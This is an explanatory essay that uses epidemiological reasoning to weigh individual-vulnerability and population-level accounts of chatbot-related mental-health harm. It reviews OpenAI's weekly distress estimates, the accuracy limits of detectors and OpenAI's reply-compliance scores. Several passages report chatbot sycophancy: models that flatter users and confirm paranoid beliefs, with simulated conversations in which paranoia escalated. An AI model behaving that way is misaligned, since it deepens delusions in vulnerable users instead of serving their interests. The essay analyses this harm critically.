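# Population-level and individual-vulnerability accounts of mental health harm from chatbots

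## The two accounts and the arithmetic behind them

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that hold conversations in fluent, personal-sounding language. Alexandre Hudon, a psychiatrist at the University of Montreal, cites an estimate in Open Forum's *AI chatbots and mental health* that more than 987 million people use them. Many users want company or emotional support as well as practical help. Some have been harmed. News reports, lawsuits and clinicians describe users who became delusional, dependent or suicidal during long periods of intensive conversation. The press calls the delusional cases "AI psychosis", which is not a diagnosis.

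According to the individual-vulnerability account, mental health harm from chatbots comes mainly from traits or illness that some users already have. According to the competing population-level account, a product's design and reach produce a predictable rate of harm, whichever users are affected. A developer who accepts the first account will try to find and protect fragile users, while one who accepts the second will change the product for everybody. Epidemiologists, who study how often disease occurs in populations and why, had much the same argument about heart disease forty years ago, and most of the tools for thinking about chatbots come from them.

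### The case for each account

People had psychotic breaks and died by suicide long before chatbots existed. The individual-vulnerability account therefore starts from the base rate, which is how common a condition is in a group before one knows anything else about its members. A product with hundreds of millions of users must have many who would have fallen ill this month regardless. Because many people now talk to chatbots about their troubles, some of these users will have done so in the nights before they fell ill, but that timing alone doesn't show that the chatbot contributed. The published cases are also a poor sample. Hudon's team analysed 71 news articles about 36 mental health crises. Suicide made up more than half of the cases whose severity was clear, only one case drew on formal clinical or police records, and reporters were inconsistent about mentioning earlier illness, drug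 use or other stresses.

There is also positive evidence for the individual-vulnerability account. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* lists vulnerabilities that decades of research have tied to the onset of psychosis, including genetic predisposition, childhood trauma, cannabis, disrupted sleep, isolation and a habit of jumping to conclusions. These all predate chatbots, and all could plausibly make nightly, emotionally intense exchanges with one more dangerous. *The Problem of Atypicality* (2025) offers a mechanism. The large language models behind these chatbots build replies from regularities across a whole population, so a reply that suits the typical reader may be dangerous to a psychiatric patient who interprets it in an unusual way.

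*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) tested something close to this. The researchers ran simulated users with various mental-health vulnerabilities against several chatbots and had an automated judge score the replies for concerning behaviour. Replies to simulated healthy adults, who had the same six kinds of intent, scored significantly lower. The researchers concluded that the risk was specific to vulnerable users rather than a general property of the chatbots. That seems a little generous to the chatbots, since their own behaviour got worse in the vulnerable users' conversations.

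Supporters of the population-level account look instead at what all users share. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) trace one shared feature to the way developers train these systems. People score sample replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards replies that score well. Because people enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, the model develops sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Both well and ill users encounter it. If it adds even a tiny risk, a user base of this size will have a steady number of casualties, though nobody can say in advance who they will be. Road deaths follow the same pattern. Each crash has its own causes, such as a tired driver or a wet bend, but the national total tends to move slowly from year to year until somebody changes the cars, the roads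 or the law.

Public health bodies have begun to talk this way. WHO's *Towards responsible AI for mental health and well-being* (2026) reports on a January 2026 workshop of more than 30 experts, whose first recommendation was to recognise generative AI use as a public mental health concern, with responses that cover all generative AI tools and not only those meant for mental health. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* goes further and warns that the scale of use "may trigger a new public health crisis", though it presents this only as a possibility. A panel described in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* was more careful, saying that chatbots are probably harming people but that nobody can measure how much.

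### Four questions that run together

Each account combines answers to four separate questions: who comes to harm, what caused the harm, where to intervene, and who is responsible. The answer to one need not settle the others, as an example from epidemiology shows. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, imagine a person whose head injury permanently upsets their balance. Many years later, the person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. Their shoes, the wind, their weight and the lack of a handrail also contributed.

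People with poor balance from an old injury are the ones who come to harm on icy paths without handrails, but the ice and the missing handrail are causes just as much as the injury is. Fixing the path is probably the sensible intervention, because nobody can undo the injury. Responsibility depends on who owned the path and what duty they had to walkers, which medical research cannot settle. Rothman and Greenland note that lawyers sometimes single out one contributing cause as the "proximate" one for legal purposes.

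The remark that a victim "was already ill" answers only the question of who comes to harm. In arguments about chatbots, people often treat it as also settling what caused the harm, what the cheapest remedy is, and who is responsible. The opposite mistake is to infer a company's guilt directly from the size of its user base. Someone could consistently believe that chatbot harm falls almost entirely on people with earlier illness, that the chatbot caused the harm, that the cheapest remedy is a change to the product, and that the company, the clinicians and the adult user share responsibility.

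Specialists divide the questions in different ways. For *Framing Responsible Design of AI for Mental Well-Being*, Cooper, Guridi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 experts in health technology, ethics, policy and clinical care. Most thought that the makers of a wellness chatbot owe users honest and complete information, and that adults who have been given it are responsible for their own choices, including overuse. Others had reservations.

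### Two meanings of "population-level"

The phrase "population-level harm" covers two patterns that call for different evidence. In one, many ordinary users are each harmed a little. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) address this pattern in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, arguing that attention to vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents hides harms that build up through widespread daily use. They propose mechanisms to investigate and do not assume that repeated use is harmful. Possible examples include compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people, all mentioned in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*. These can develop even when the chatbot writes nothing overtly unsafe.

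In the other pattern, the harm is severe, falls on a few people, and is predictable only in total. A psychiatric nurse practitioner whom Cooper and colleagues interviewed gave the example of lamotrigine, a drug for bipolar disorder. About one patient in 1,000 has a serious skin reaction that can be fatal. Of every 100,000 people prescribed the drug, about 100 will have the reaction, but the prescribing doctor cannot tell in advance which patients they will be.

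Population-level reasoning can be used to defend a chatbot, by counting the people it has comforted, as well as to criticise it, by counting deaths. The lamotrigine example was part of such a defence. Most of the interviewees with backgrounds in medicine, health policy and health technology thought that benefits for many users could justify severe risks for a few, provided the makers disclosed the risks clearly, as drug regulators already accept for some breakthrough medicines. Interviewees from ethics and human-centred design mostly disliked this reasoning. One of them, citing the death of a boy who had used the companion chatbot Character.AI, asked Cooper and colleagues whether weighing outcomes across a population was "the best we can do".

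### Rose's sick individuals and sick populations

"Sick individuals and sick populations", a 1985 paper by the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose, is the classic treatment of the underlying problem. Doctors naturally ask why a particular patient got a disease at a particular time. Rose also asked why one population has so much more of a disease than another. The two questions can have different answers. Blood pressure varied about as much among middle-aged men in London's civil service as among middle-aged Kenyan nomads, perhaps for the same largely genetic reasons, but the whole London distribution was higher. A researcher who studied only Londoners might fully explain why one civil servant had higher blood pressure than another and never find out why hypertension was common in London and absent among the nomads.

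Rose distinguished the causes of cases, which explain why particular people get sick, from the causes of incidence, which explain why a population has as much disease as it does. The distinction matters most when everyone has the same exposure. Rose observed that if everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, the usual studies would lead researchers to conclude that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only susceptibility would separate the sick from the healthy.

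Real data show a milder version of this. *Economic and social determinants of disease*, Marmot's 2001 commentary on Rose's paper, reports that age, smoking and employment level together explained only 7% of the variation in lung cancer deaths between individual British civil servants. Most smokers do not die of lung cancer, but smokers accounted for 95% of the lung cancer deaths among these civil servants.

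Users of the same chatbot in the same week meet much the same model. Comparing users who came to harm with users who did not therefore can't reveal the chatbot's effect, because both groups used it. The comparison can only pick up differences between the users, such as illness, isolation and trauma. Research confined to users will thus tend to support the individual-vulnerability account whether or not it is true. Exposure does vary somewhat, because people spend different amounts of time with chatbots, companies replace one model with another, and some people never use a chatbot. Evidence about the causes of incidence has to come from those differences. Marmot draws a parallel with villages, some of which have clean water, where comparing children within one village may yield advice about boiling water but comparing the villages may lead to a new water supply.

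Each kind of cause has its own style of prevention. A high-risk strategy means finding the people most at risk and protecting them. Rose thought this strategy fits the treatment to the person, motivates both patient and doctor, and directs scarce resources to where they do the most good. But he objected that it leaves the underlying cause in place, so every generation needs the same protection. Screening is expensive and tends to attract the people who need it least. The strategy also requires individuals to live differently from everyone around them.

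Predictions of who will become ill are weak. In a British heart disease study that Rose cited, the most alarming group was the 2% of men who had both risk factors and early signs of disease. Over five years 22% of them had a heart attack, a very high rate, but most of them had none, and 88% of the heart attacks happened to other men.

A population strategy lowers the risk of everyone exposed, usually by changing the product or the environment. In Rose's data, mothers under 30 each had a very small chance of bearing a child with Down's syndrome, but there were so many of them that they accounted for about half the cases. Mothers of 40 and over, whose individual risk was far higher, accounted for 13%. The prevention paradox is that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk, so a measure that helps a population may offer little to each member. Later writers tend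 to stress one half of this paradox or the other. *The Paradox of Suicide Prevention* stresses where the cases come from, noting that moderate drinkers account for more of the burden of alcohol than heavy drinkers do. *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention* stresses the small benefit to each participant, and argues that it gives prevention an "individualising pull" towards whoever looks most likely to benefit.

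Rose was more open about the drawbacks of the population strategy than some of his admirers. Individuals have little motive to take part, and doctors rarely see a grateful patient. More seriously, a small risk can easily outweigh the small benefit to each person. In a trial of the cholesterol drug clofibrate, the treatment seems to have killed more people than it saved, even though it caused fatal complications in only about one person in 1,000 each year. *Combating Disease Mongering* criticizes readers for adopting Rose's argument for shifting the whole population while overlooking these warnings.

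Rose concluded from the clofibrate episode that we may presume it safe to remove an unnatural exposure, but that advocates of a new protective measure must show it is safe. Making a chatbot less flattering looks like removing an exposure, while having it interrupt millions of conversations with crisis messages looks more like adding a protective measure.

*Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out that the high-risk strategy can be more efficient than the population strategy when many of the cases arise inside a high-risk group. *The High-benefit Approach* adds that the people at highest risk are not always the ones who benefit from treatment. Epidemiologists use the term effect heterogeneity for such differences, where the same exposure affects people more or less strongly or in different directions. Rose thought the two strategies seldom had to compete, but gave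 priority to finding and controlling the causes of incidence.

### Measuring a harm

Most of the argument depends on four quantities, including prevalence and incidence. *Summary of Epidemiologic Measures of Occurrence* (Ricchetti-Masterson, Lopes and Yeatts, 2013) defines prevalence as the proportion of a population living with a condition at a given point or over a given period. Incidence counts only new cases, either as the proportion of people who develop the condition during follow-up or as a rate per unit of time at risk. A survey that finds many distressed people among a chatbot's users has measured prevalence, and those people may have been distressed before they started using the chatbot.

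Relative risk, or RR, compares groups:

RR = risk among people exposed ÷ risk among comparable people not exposed

The course text *measures of association* explains that a relative risk of 1 means no difference in risk between two groups. A relative risk of 2 means one group has double the risk of the other, but it doesn't show how large either risk is. A risk of two in a million is double a risk of one in a million, and both are very small.

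The attributable fraction among the exposed is the share of their cases that would not have occurred without the exposure. Suppose the risk without the exposure is R. With it, the risk is RR × R, so the extra risk is (RR − 1) × R, and dividing the extra by the total gives

attributable fraction = (RR − 1) ÷ RR

An RR of 1.2 gives one sixth, or about 17%, and an RR of 2 gives one half. For a population in which only a proportion p has the exposure, *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives Levin's formula, p(RR − 1) ÷ (1 + p(RR − 1)). This reduces to the simple formula, (RR − 1) ÷ RR, when p is 1.

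The formula assumes that the exposure causes the difference between the groups. It also counts only excess cases, those that would not have occurred during the period without the exposure. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes the distinction that the epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins drew between excess cases and etiologic cases. An etiologic case is any in which the exposure played a causal part, including one that it only brought forward. If a chatbot causes a breakdown in March that would otherwise have happened in September, the case is etiologic, but the year's total is the same and the attributable fraction does not include it.

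### Two invented scenarios

The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic. Of 1,000,000 chatbot users, 1% (10,000 people) are vulnerable to some serious outcome, such as a first psychotic episode. Without the chatbot, the yearly risk would be 1,000 per 100,000 for the vulnerable group and 20 per 100,000 for the other 990,000 users. In scenario A, the chatbot raises everyone's risk by 20%. In scenario B, it doubles the vulnerable group's risk and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

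| | Vulnerable group | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Yearly cases without the chatbot | 100 | 198 | 298 |
| Cases added in scenario A | 20 | about 40 | about 60 |
| Cases added in scenario B | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In Scenario A, harm is spread across ordinary users, and the assumed numbers produce the prevention paradox. Yearly risk rises by 200 per 100,000 for vulnerable users and by only 4 per 100,000 for ordinary users. But two thirds of the added cases occur among ordinary users, because there are 99 times as many of them. Fully protecting the vulnerable group would therefore still leave about 40 of the 60 added cases.

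In scenario B, the chatbot harms only a few people, all of them vulnerable, but the total is predictable. If the cases arise independently, another million users with the same mix would very probably produce between 360 and 440 cases a year, compared with roughly 300 without the chatbot. The company could forecast the excess without knowing who would be harmed. The individual-vulnerability account is therefore right about who comes to harm in scenario B, while the population-level account is also right that the product produces a predictable rate.

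A reporter who looked into the victims' histories in scenario A would find that 120 of about 358 cases, roughly a third, came from the vulnerable 1% of users. But the chatbot raised everyone's risk in the same proportion, so vulnerable people would have made up a third of the cases without it too. The reporter would therefore be wrong to conclude from their share that the chatbot is dangerous only to them. In scenario B, the chatbot raises their share from a third to a half. Telling the two scenarios apart requires knowing whether the share changed, and case histories can't show that without a comparison group.

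The attributable fraction in scenario A is one sixth in both groups. In scenario B it is one half among the vulnerable, zero among the rest, and 25% overall. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that some users credit chatbots with easing suicidal thoughts, but neither scenario includes any benefit. If the chatbot in scenario B also halved the risk of ordinary users, it would prevent 99 cases among them while causing 100 among the vulnerable. Because of this effect heterogeneity, a study of the average user would correctly find practically no effect, even though the chatbot had made 100 vulnerable people ill.

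### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Kenneth Rothman, an American epidemiologist, proposed a model in 1976 in which a single case can have several causes acting together. Under this model, we can't answer whether vulnerability or the chatbot caused the 100 added cases in scenario B, because the question wrongly assumes that only one of them can be the cause.

Rothman and Greenland define a cause of a particular case as an earlier event, condition or characteristic without which the disease would not have occurred when it did, other conditions being the same. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of such things that together make the disease inevitable. Each member is a component cause, usually drawn as a slice of a pie. If any slice is missing, that pie does not produce the disease. One person's pie might consist of a family tendency to psychosis, three weeks of bad sleep, few visitors, and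 a chatbot that agrees the neighbours are listening. If those four form a minimal set, each was necessary to the case and none was enough alone. Other people may fall ill from other sets of causes, some of which do not include a chatbot.

Rothman and Greenland use made-up rates of head and neck cancer to show that the shares of cases due to different causes can add up to more than 100%. Per 100,000 people a year, there is 1 case among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among drinkers who do not smoke, 4 among smokers who do not drink, and 12 among people who do both. Among people who do both, the rate would fall from 12 to 3 without smoking, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. It would fall from 12 to 4 without drinking, so drinking accounts for 67%. The two shares add up to 142% because some cases needed both exposures and are counted twice.

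The vulnerable users in scenario B have 200 cases a year with the chatbot. Without it they would have 100, so the chatbot's share is 50%. If these 10,000 people still had the chatbot but only the ordinary risk, they would have 2 cases. If the vulnerability really causes the difference, its share is 99%, and the two shares total 149%. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that vulnerability explains 99% of the cases and leaves 1% for the product. Critics made the same mistake about a 1970s paper by scientists at the US National Institutes of Health, which attributed as much as 40% of cancer to occupational exposures. They added up the shares due to smoking, diet and alcohol and objected that there was not enough cancer left over. The 40% may well have been too high, but that objection fails because the total of such shares, in Rothman and Greenland's words, "has no upper limit".

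The same two writers also borrow an example from poultry farming. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn sees only one strain turn yellow, and calls the condition genetic. A neighbour who keeps only the susceptible strain, and feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, blames the diet. Both observations are accurate. Someone who compares many kinds of people using one chatbot is like the first farmer, and someone who compares similar people with and without the chatbot is like the second.

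The strength of a cause therefore depends on how common the other contributing causes are in the population. The same chatbot may do little harm among well-rested people with friends nearby but carry a large relative risk where many people live alone and sleep badly. A relative risk measured in one country or year may not hold in another.

Several psychiatric accounts of chatbot harm fit this model, however readers classify them. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, tentatively propose that a user's existing vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with the chatbot's flattery and false statements. Dohnány and colleagues describe a loop in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's beliefs. They ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each, with one copy of GPT-4o-mini playing a user with some degree of paranoia and another playing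 the chatbot. Each side's paranoia increased the other's. Because both sides were software, the result is some evidence of how the model adapts to a paranoid partner but very little evidence about patients.

It is hard to show from data that particular cases needed both causes. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an example with two people and two exposures. Either exposure alone makes one of the two people ill, and both together make both people ill. These counts would result if each person were sensitive to a different exposure and the exposures never interacted. They would also result if one person became ill from either exposure and the other only from the combination. Rates can therefore show how much harm there is and in which groups without showing which people needed both causes.

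To tell scenario A from scenario B, a researcher would need four rates that are not available for chatbots: the yearly incidence among vulnerable people and among everyone else, each with and without the chatbot. Hudon writes in Open Forum that nobody can yet say reliably how common these harms are or whether they are becoming more frequent, and that researchers also lack good data on how many people use chatbots safely.

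## OpenAI's estimates of distress among ChatGPT users

Only the companies that run chatbots can see all the conversations, so any count of troubled users has to come from them. OpenAI published the best-known count in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* on October 27, 2025. The company estimated that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania, about 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

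OpenAI gave only percentages. Gizmodo multiplied them by ChatGPT's weekly users, about 800 million at the time, to estimate the number of people, and by OpenAI's figure of 18 billion messages a week to estimate the number of messages. The last row of the table uses the same method for emotional attachment.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
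| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
| Emotional attachment | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

Some users show more than one kind of sign and are counted in more than one row, so the total number of people could be from 1.2 million to just under 3 million. In the suicide row, the share of messages includes implicit indicators, but the share of users covers only explicit ones, so the row's 1.2 million users exclude people who only hint at suicide.

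### Signs in conversations

These figures estimate prevalence over one week. OpenAI counted signs of distress in conversations, which do not establish that the user is ill. Someone who types that the neighbours are inserting thoughts into her head may be psychotic or may be drafting a novel. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said in December 2025 that its own suicide detector deliberately flags fictional scenarios.

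OpenAI did not estimate how common the same signs are among people who never use ChatGPT, or report what happened to anyone afterwards. There are also no earlier figures. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, OpenAI's investigators at first looked for problems like fraud and foreign influence operations, and the company was not yet searching conversations for self-harm or distress. Weekly figures going back a few years might have shown whether the rate changed when OpenAI replaced one model with another.

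Dawn's *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT* described the figures as one of the company's most direct statements on how AI "can exacerbate mental health issues". The figures don't show this, because OpenAI could have found the same 0.15% whether ChatGPT had made all of those people worse or helped them all.

OpenAI's later posts on the subject contain no new prevalence estimate. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), which OpenAI published in February, put weekly users at more than 900 million. If the old percentages still held, about 630,000 of them would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.35 million would show signs of suicidal intent. In November 2026, *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who seek emotional support from chatbots, still cited the 0.15% figure. OpenAI released figures on teenagers that October, but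 they covered exposure and not distress. Fewer than 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours on ChatGPT without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026).

Research on Claude comes a little closer to measuring an effect. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 0.076% of conversations had severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that they could leave the user with badly mistaken beliefs. At an assumed 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 conversations daily, along with an estimated 300,000 involving a severely vulnerable user. There was evidence that distortion had actually occurred in 0.048% of conversations. The similarity of these percentages to OpenAI's 0.07% means little, because OpenAI's figure is a share of people over a week rather than a share of conversations. A person who has twenty conversations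 in a week has twenty chances to be included in it.

Rates of harm also depend on the choice of denominator. *Who's in Charge?* found that technical work such as software development made up about 40% of Claude's use and carried minimal risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites Anthropic's estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", a category that includes emotional support and companionship. If all the conversations with severe reality distortion potential were affective, they would make up about one in 38 affective conversations. Some surely fall outside that category, but a tiny share of all users can still be a much larger share of the people who go to a chatbot for comfort.

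### Weekly signs and yearly surveys

Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, cite a US government survey in which 5.2% of adults, about 13.2 million people, reported serious thoughts of suicide. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% looks reassuring by comparison, and could even be taken to mean that ChatGPT users are 35 times less likely than other people to be suicidal.

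But the survey asks about the past year, and converting a weekly share into a yearly one requires knowing how fast people move in and out of the group. Suppose the same 800 million people used ChatGPT every week for a year. If the same 1.2 million of them showed signs each week, the yearly share would be 0.15%. If 1.2 million new people did each week, it would be 52 times as large, or 7.8%. OpenAI's estimate is therefore compatible with a yearly share far below the survey's or 50% above it.

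The definitions also differ. In the 2023 round of the survey, 5.0% of adults had serious thoughts of suicide, but only 1.4% had made a plan, according to a government release reposted by Publicnow. OpenAI's user figure covers explicit signs of planning or intent, so that difference alone should make it lower than the survey's figure for serious thoughts. Every survey respondent is asked about suicidal thoughts, whereas OpenAI can count only people who raise the subject with ChatGPT, which many use for homework or recipes. ChatGPT's users also live all over the world and include teenagers.

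### The base-rate defence and the duty that comes with reach

OpenAI prefaced its estimates by saying that symptoms and distress are "universally present in human societies", so some will appear in ChatGPT conversations as the user base grows. This base-rate defence correctly answers anyone who reads 1.2 million as a count of people harmed by ChatGPT, since an email service of the same size would also carry many suicidal messages.

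People already in trouble may also have reasons to turn to a chatbot. *Mental Health Treatment among Adults Who Had Serious Thoughts of Suicide* (2026), a survey brief from the US agency SAMHSA, found that only about half of these adults had received treatment in the past year. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) describes chatbots as de facto crisis support in a strained care system.

The defence does not show that ChatGPT is harmless. In the invented scenario B, the chatbot added 100 cases to the 298 that would have occurred anyway, and its maker could still have truthfully said that breakdowns happen everywhere.

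The defence is weakest for emotional attachment. Psychosis and suicidal intent existed long before ChatGPT, but nobody was attached to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it. Lonely users might otherwise have become attached to something else, and some attachments may do no harm, but there is still no base rate for attachment to ChatGPT in human societies in general.

Critics responded to OpenAI by pointing to the number of people affected. Jason Nagata, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco who studies young adults' use of technology, said in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) that a small percentage can be a lot of people at a population level. To conclude that OpenAI has an obligation to these people, one must also argue that a company in weekly conversation with more than a million possibly suicidal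 people has an unusual power to help or hurt them, whatever made them suicidal. Similarly, most of us expect railway companies to put up fences, even though they do not cause the despair that brings some people to the tracks.

OpenAI differs from a telephone company, which nobody expects to listen in on its callers, because ChatGPT writes half of each conversation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to acknowledging this difference in a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson. In the transcript published by The Singju Post (2025), Altman says he loses most sleep over "very small decisions" about how the model behaves, because it talks to hundreds of millions of people.

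This duty would hold even if ChatGPT had never made anybody ill, because it concerns who is responsible and where to intervene rather than what caused the distress. It is also rather vague, since reaching suicidal users gives a company a reason to do something for them but doesn't settle whether it should offer a helpline number, change the chatbot's style of reply or call the police.

### Altman's argument and the expected deaths

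In the same interview, Altman estimated that perhaps 1,500 people a week talk to ChatGPT and still die by suicide. He based this on figures of about 15,000 suicides a week and about 10% of the world talking to ChatGPT. He said that these people "probably talked about it" and that "we probably didn't save their lives."

The first number is slightly high. WHO estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, which is about 14,000 a week, and a tenth of that is 1,400. The 10% is reasonable for a product with 800 million users, but the calculation also assumes that those users die by suicide at the world's average rate. WHO's *Mental Health, Brain Health and Substance Use* notes that 73% of suicides in 2021 occurred in low- and middle-income countries, and ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in country and age. The true number could be well above or below 1,400.

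Whatever the number of ChatGPT users who die by suicide each week, it reflects only the overlap between people who use ChatGPT and people who die by suicide. About a tenth of the world's people have birthdays between January 1 and the first week of February, and by the same reasoning about 1,400 of them die by suicide each week.

Altman's claim that these people probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide doesn't follow from this calculation, and he offered no data for it. It also doesn't follow that ChatGPT merely failed to save them, since some might have lived if they hadn't used it. Other people may be alive because of ChatGPT. Altman said he hears about such cases all day, and there is a little published evidence of this kind about another chatbot. In a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 3% reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts, but Elbarbary and colleagues, who reviewed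 the survey, had serious concerns about bias in it.

If using ChatGPT raised every user's risk of suicide by 1%, there would be 14 more deaths a week, or about 730 a year, but no one would be able to detect them in the totals. A 1% rise among a tenth of the population increases the overall number by 0.1%, which is one extra death a week in a country with 1,000 weekly suicides. If suicides occur independently, a weekly count of 14,000 will often be 100 higher or lower by chance alone. Real trends are larger still, such as the 5% rise in the US rate between 2020 and 2022.

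Even if researchers could randomly assign people to use ChatGPT or not, they would struggle to detect a 1% rise in suicides. For the conventional 80% chance of detecting it, they would need to observe roughly 158,000 suicides in each group. At 1,400 a week, that is more than two years of suicides among all ChatGPT users.

Demographers would eventually notice a large effect. If ChatGPT doubled its users' risk of suicide, there would be 1,400 extra deaths a week, a 10% increase worldwide. The WHO figure used here could not show such an increase because it is for the year before ChatGPT came out. Flat national statistics could rule out an increase that large, but they would still be consistent with ChatGPT causing or preventing hundreds of deaths a year.

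Researchers are more likely to detect an effect on outcomes that are more common than suicide. WHO reports indications of more than 20 suicide attempts for every adult who dies by suicide, so a 1% rise in attempts would mean about 280 more a week among ChatGPT users. Psychiatric records also cover people who never attempt suicide.

### A detector that is right one time in eight

Altman wondered aloud whether OpenAI could have been "more proactive". A company that wants to reach out to suicidal users must first identify them, as any high-risk strategy requires. This is surprisingly hard because the signs are rare.

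Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else that it correctly leaves alone. Take a detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and run it for a week on a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are true cases. It flags 1,425 of them and misses 75. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 users, which is 9,985 people. The share of flags that are right is then

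1,425 ÷ (1,425 + 9,985) ≈ 12.5%

or about one in eight. Across 800 million users, the detector would produce about 9.1 million flags a week, 8 million of them mistaken, and would still miss 60,000 people.

Better sensitivity hardly helps, because even if a detector caught every true case, only 13% of the users it flagged would be true cases. To raise that share to half, it would need a specificity of about 99.86%, wrongly flagging no more than one ordinary user in 700. OpenAI acknowledges the problem in a footnote, where it compares its task to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the true cases, but it doesn't publish its sensitivity or specificity.

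The same difficulty affects the estimates. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its numbers significantly. Suppose its system flagged 0.15% of users, or 1.2 million people, and the company reported that share without correction. If the system wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary users, about two thirds of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. OpenAI may well correct for such errors, and missed cases would lower the estimate.

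The consequences of a false alarm depend on how the company responds. Anthropic shows a banner with links to helplines, which briefly irritates a user flagged by mistake. Human review takes far more labor. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each of 9.1 million flags, OpenAI would need about 19,000 people working full time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the actual team as tiny and unable to keep up. Altman told Carlson it would be "very reasonable" to call the authorities when a young person talks seriously about suicide and the company cannot reach the parents, though he stressed that this was not yet a final position. If only one flag in eight is correct, seven of every eight such calls would be mistakes.

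More information about each user should make distress easier to detect accurately. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next for a limited time. The trusted contact feature that OpenAI announced in February makes false alarms somewhat less upsetting by letting adult users choose in advance who receives them.

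Missed cases are also a problem. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to parent accounts, which received no alerts. A detector with 95% sensitivity would almost never miss a dozen such accounts. The system may have detected the conversations but classified them as not serious enough for an alert, though parents would not be informed in either case.

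The sum also counts people as either suicidal or not, although risk comes in degrees. Elbarbary and colleagues describe an experiment with 9,000 replies from three chatbots to questions that experts had graded by risk. All three declined the very-high-risk questions, and two of them always answered the very-low-risk ones. The chatbots did not meaningfully distinguish among the intermediate risk levels.

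### How OpenAI scored the replies

A developer can avoid relying on the detector by changing how the model replies to everyone. OpenAI did this on October 3, 2025, with an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and most of its October post is about the results. The company had written guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing good and bad replies in sensitive conversations. More than 170 clinicians helped with the wider effort. OpenAI then measured how often replies fell short of the guides. It reported that this rate dropped by 65% to 80% in live traffic, and it also reported results from two other kinds of test.

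| Area | Fall in non-compliant replies, live traffic | Compliance on hard test cases, August to October | Fall in undesired replies, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 27% to 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% to 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% to 97% | 42% |

In the first two columns, OpenAI compared the update with the version of GPT-5 it had released on August 15. In the third, psychiatrists and psychologists compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model, on just over 1,800 replies in all. They found smaller improvements in every row, but that doesn't prove that the automated scores are inflated, because the baselines and conversations were different.

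The choice of test cases is a more definite reason to distrust the rise from 27% to 92%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. The August model was therefore bound to score badly, which made the later improvement look larger. On two older self-harm tests, scores rose less, from 87.4% to 93.3% and from 80.5% to 89.0%, so failures fell by a little under half. Another language model graded all of these tests, and OpenAI cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

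For ordinary traffic, OpenAI reported a 65% reduction in replies that fell short, but not how common those replies were before or after. If one in ten replies to the 9 million weekly messages with suicidal signs used to fall short, the number of bad replies fell from 900,000 a week to 315,000. If the rate was one in a thousand, the number fell from 9,000 to 3,150. The reduction is welcome in both cases, but a regulator would want to know how many bad replies remain.

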